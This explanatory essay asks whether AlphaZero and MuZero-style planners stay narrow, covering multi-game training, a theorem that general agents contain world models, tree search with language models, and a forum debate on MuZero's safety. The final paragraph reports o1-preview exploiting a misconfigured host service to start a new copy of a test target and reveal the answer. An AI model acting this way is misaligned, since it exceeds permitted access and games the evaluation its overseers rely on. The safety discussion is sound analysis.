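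The comparison didn't include games outside the training set. Anand and colleagues trained a MuZero agent on 45 robot-arm tasks and tested it on new ones, where it failed more than four times out of five. Training on varied tasks reliably helps an agent handle those tasks, but its effect on other tasks is much less certain.

### Why 26 games don't make one large world

ScaleZero's plans are no broader than those of an agent that plays one game. No action in Pong produces a screen from Seaquest, so an accurate model that starts from a Pong screen will predict only more Pong screens. Adding a twenty-seventh game would let the agent play that game, but its plans in Pong would stay the same.

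A plan can cover two domains only if actions in one affect the other. Suppose a household robot learns to cook in one simulator and to drive in another. It might become good at both and still never plan a drive to the shop for a missing ingredient, because nothing in its training connects the car to the kitchen. It could learn that connection in a single simulator that contained both.

The number of domains in the training data is therefore a poor guide to how broadly a system plans. A single environment with many things that affect each other can support much broader plans than 26 separate games. Ordinary text also connects domains, as when a description of a dinner party mentions the shopping, the cost, the cooking and a quarrel between the guests.

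Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), is a step towards this kind of environment. It learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then practised inside that model instead of the real one. Afterwards it could sometimes obtain diamonds in the real game, which requires a long chain of collecting materials and making tools. These activities all belong to one game, but unlike Pong and Seaquest, they affect each other.

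### What an agent has to know to pursue many goals

A learned model can also become broader when the agent has to pursue more goals in the same environment. For example, the robot's model of the corridor could leave out the lamp while the robot's only goal was to reach the exit, but would need to include it if the robot also had to turn the lamp on or off whenever someone asked.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a general version of this idea. Researchers use the term *world model* for many things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators and video generators among them, and says that even a policy can count as containing a model implicitly. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of the probability that an action in one state leads to another particular state.

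Their theorem makes these assumptions about the environment:

- It has a finite number of states and at least two actions.
- Its probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent always sees the complete state.

The agent receives a goal and chooses actions by a fixed rule, with no randomness. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as "reach the switch, then reach the exit", or a choice between several sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

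Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can work out an estimate P̂ of each probability. For n greater than 1, its error is limited by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

These are some values of the limit:

| True probability P | Subgoals n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
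| 0.5 | 501 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

An agent that can handle longer sequences of subgoals must have a more accurate model, even if it fails often, as in the fourth row. But the agent can still be unaware of rare events. In the last row, the possible error is twice the true probability, so the agent's choices might not show that the event can happen.

### How an agent's choices reveal its model

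The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Its choice shows which of them is more likely to succeed.

Suppose pressing a faulty switch turns on a light with probability 0.7, and an agent will press it ten times. It must first choose between "the light comes on more than k times" and "the light comes on at most k times". When k is 6, "more than" has a 65% chance of being right, so the best agent chooses it. When k is 7, "more than" has only a 38% chance, so the best agent chooses "at most". An observer who sees the choice change at 7 out of 10 can estimate that the switch works about 70% of the time.

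The agent contains a world model in the sense that its responses to different values of k contain enough information to recover the probability. It might not store the number 0.7 anywhere, and it might have learned a separate response to every value of k.

Richens and colleagues also showed why the goals need more than one step. They proved that if an agent only tries to affect the next state, an observer can't learn anything useful about the probabilities from its choices, even if the agent does this perfectly, so such an agent doesn't need a world model.

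The method was tested on a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities, and the average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### What the theorem implies about broad planners

The theorem gives a reason to expect that agents with a wide range of goals will have broad models, even if engineers never build a model into them. The simulator objection is therefore less useful as a guide to general agents, because an agent without a rules simulator or a separate learned model might still have learned almost everything it needs to plan.

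AlphaZero's training never required this kind of generality, because its only goal is to win. Marcus complained that the AlphaGo programs couldn't follow an instruction to lose territory deliberately, and an agent that met the theorem's conditions would have to handle many goals of that kind. The theorem doesn't imply that a strong planner with one goal has to learn about anything else, so it is compatible with AlphaZero staying narrow.

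The theorem also can't show that a general agent will consider anything outside its environment. An agent that could bring about any achievable sequence of chess positions would need an excellent model of chess, but it wouldn't need to know that computers exist. The theorem assumes that every state can lead to every other, so it doesn't cover a collection of separate Atari games. It could still apply to an individual game that met its conditions, but it gives no reason to expect plans that combine games.

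Richens and colleagues caution that their proof shows only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. They add that adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge of cause and effect than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent could therefore know enough for every goal in its usual environment and still fail in another.

The requirement that the agent sees everything is unrealistic outside simple games. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims a similar result for agents that see only part of their environment. If this result holds, the link between achieving many goals and having a broad model could apply to more realistic settings, though it would still concern what the agent knows and wouldn't imply any particular way of planning.

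### Broad training and unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system copes with unfamiliar games. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve all the games.

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of breadth than 26 games that were all in the training data. But the systems tested on it are not known to use MCTS, so we can't tell from their scores how AlphaZero's search would perform with a broader model.

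### Why language models don't search like AlphaZero

AlphaZero's search hasn't worked well so far with language models, even though they already know something about almost every domain. Jang explained why in his interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast.

A position in Go has at most 361 possible moves. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write 10⁵⁰ different ten-token thoughts. AlphaZero's selection formula relies on the search returning to the same moves many times. Jang pointed out that a language model will probably never produce the same thought twice, so almost every branch would have either one visit or none. In the worked example with moves A, B and C, the search turned away from B after repeated bad results, which it couldn't have done if it had tried B only once.

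AlphaZero can also use its value network to judge unfinished games, but most reasoning problems have no equally reliable way to judge a half-finished answer. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested there was no way to improve the next step of such reasoning without solving the whole problem. Jang thought this was too strong, because researchers have worked on applying MCTS and MuZero to robotics and similar problems where actions are continuous.

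Jang also worried that AlphaZero's selection formula might be too greedy for language and lead a model to obvious thoughts that are correct but don't help solve the problem. He observed that language models already do something that looks like human reasoning without building an explicit tree, though he thought some form of forward search might return.

These difficulties are consistent with where tree search has worked with language-model technology. MAV can search because board games have a limited number of moves and Stockfish can provide good training evaluations. Schultz and colleagues say that how to design good value functions for general conversation is still an open question. AlphaProof can search for mathematical proofs because Lean checks every step. Jang similarly said that mathematics often involves a logical search in which you can back up and try another path, while a business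 negotiation is less like a tree.

The systems that clearly use AlphaZero's kind of search have models of games, proofs or other restricted domains, while systems with very broad knowledge seem to plan in some other way. So we have evidence of what happens when either the search or the knowledge is limited, but not of what a strong tree search would do with an accurate model of a large part of the world.

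### Does MuZero's training keep it safe?

Participants in an AI safety forum discussed whether MuZero's safety would carry over to a system with a broader model. One argued that a system's danger depends on how much freedom its training process has to find solutions its designers didn't intend, not on whether it is labeled "reinforcement learning." Although MuZero can discover superhuman strategies, the participant was confident that it wouldn't turn into a general superintelligence with a strong desire for paperclips, because the structure of its game guides its training.

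Another participant asked whether this would still be true of a system that could learn an open-ended model of the world and of itself. The first participant thought a version of the argument would still hold. A computer powerful enough to try every possible program and keep the one with the highest reward might choose a program that nobody could have predicted, but no real training process can search like this. When rewards are rare and distant, training needs guidance from the environment, extra rewards or some other source, or it probably won't find anything that works. That guidance also gives people some idea of where the training will lead.

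The second participant replied that training could have enough guidance to work and still produce surprising solutions. Someone who reads MuZero's code can predict that its chess strategies will probably win games, but not what those strategies will be. Human civilization is a more worrying example, because someone who knew how the brain learns couldn't have predicted that people would invent nuclear weapons.

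The first participant agreed with this. By the end, both accepted that improved versions of MuZero in more general environments could do surprising things and would be more concerning. They differed mainly in emphasis. One stressed that real training is always far from an unrestricted search, and the other stressed that this doesn't make the results of training predictable.

The argument for MuZero's safety is good, but it depends more on the game than on MuZero. In chess, even an unexpected strategy is a series of chess moves. An open-ended environment would also guide training, but it would include many more ways to earn a reward, and some could involve people, money or the computer that runs the system. Guidance that makes training efficient doesn't necessarily steer it away from these.

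### Agents that keep learning from experience

David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on these programs, wants to build agents with far fewer limits on what they can learn. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence. He thinks language models are fundamentally limited because they learn from human knowledge, and he prefers agents that learn by trial and error, as AlphaZero did when it surpassed human players without studying their games.

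In April 2025, Silver and Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, published a paper calling for an "Era of Experience". According to The Decoder, their proposal centres on world models that let agents predict the consequences of their actions. The agents would also keep learning for months or years instead of staying fixed after training. Silver has said his company aims to build a superintelligence that discovers "the foundations of all knowledge" for itself.

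This kind of agent would lack most of the features that kept MuZero narrow, such as training on a single game. An agent that learned continuously in the real world would see how its actions affected people and machines, and could use that knowledge in its plans whenever doing so helped it earn a reward. Its model might be unreliable at first in unfamiliar situations, but the agent would keep collecting the data needed to correct the model's mistakes.

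Silver's proposal doesn't show that such an agent can work. MuZero needed billions of frames of practice in games that it could restart after every failure, and an agent in the real world would have to learn from much less. But if such an agent did work, we could infer very little about its behavior from the fact that AlphaZero stays within its games.

There is already some evidence that broad agents can go beyond the tasks people give them. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) describes a security test of o1-preview, a broadly trained language model. The program it was supposed to attack had failed to start, so o1-preview used a misconfigured service on the computer hosting the test to start a new copy that revealed the answer. Because o1-preview also had open-ended software tools, it is hard to tell how much of this behavior came from its training, its planning or those tools.
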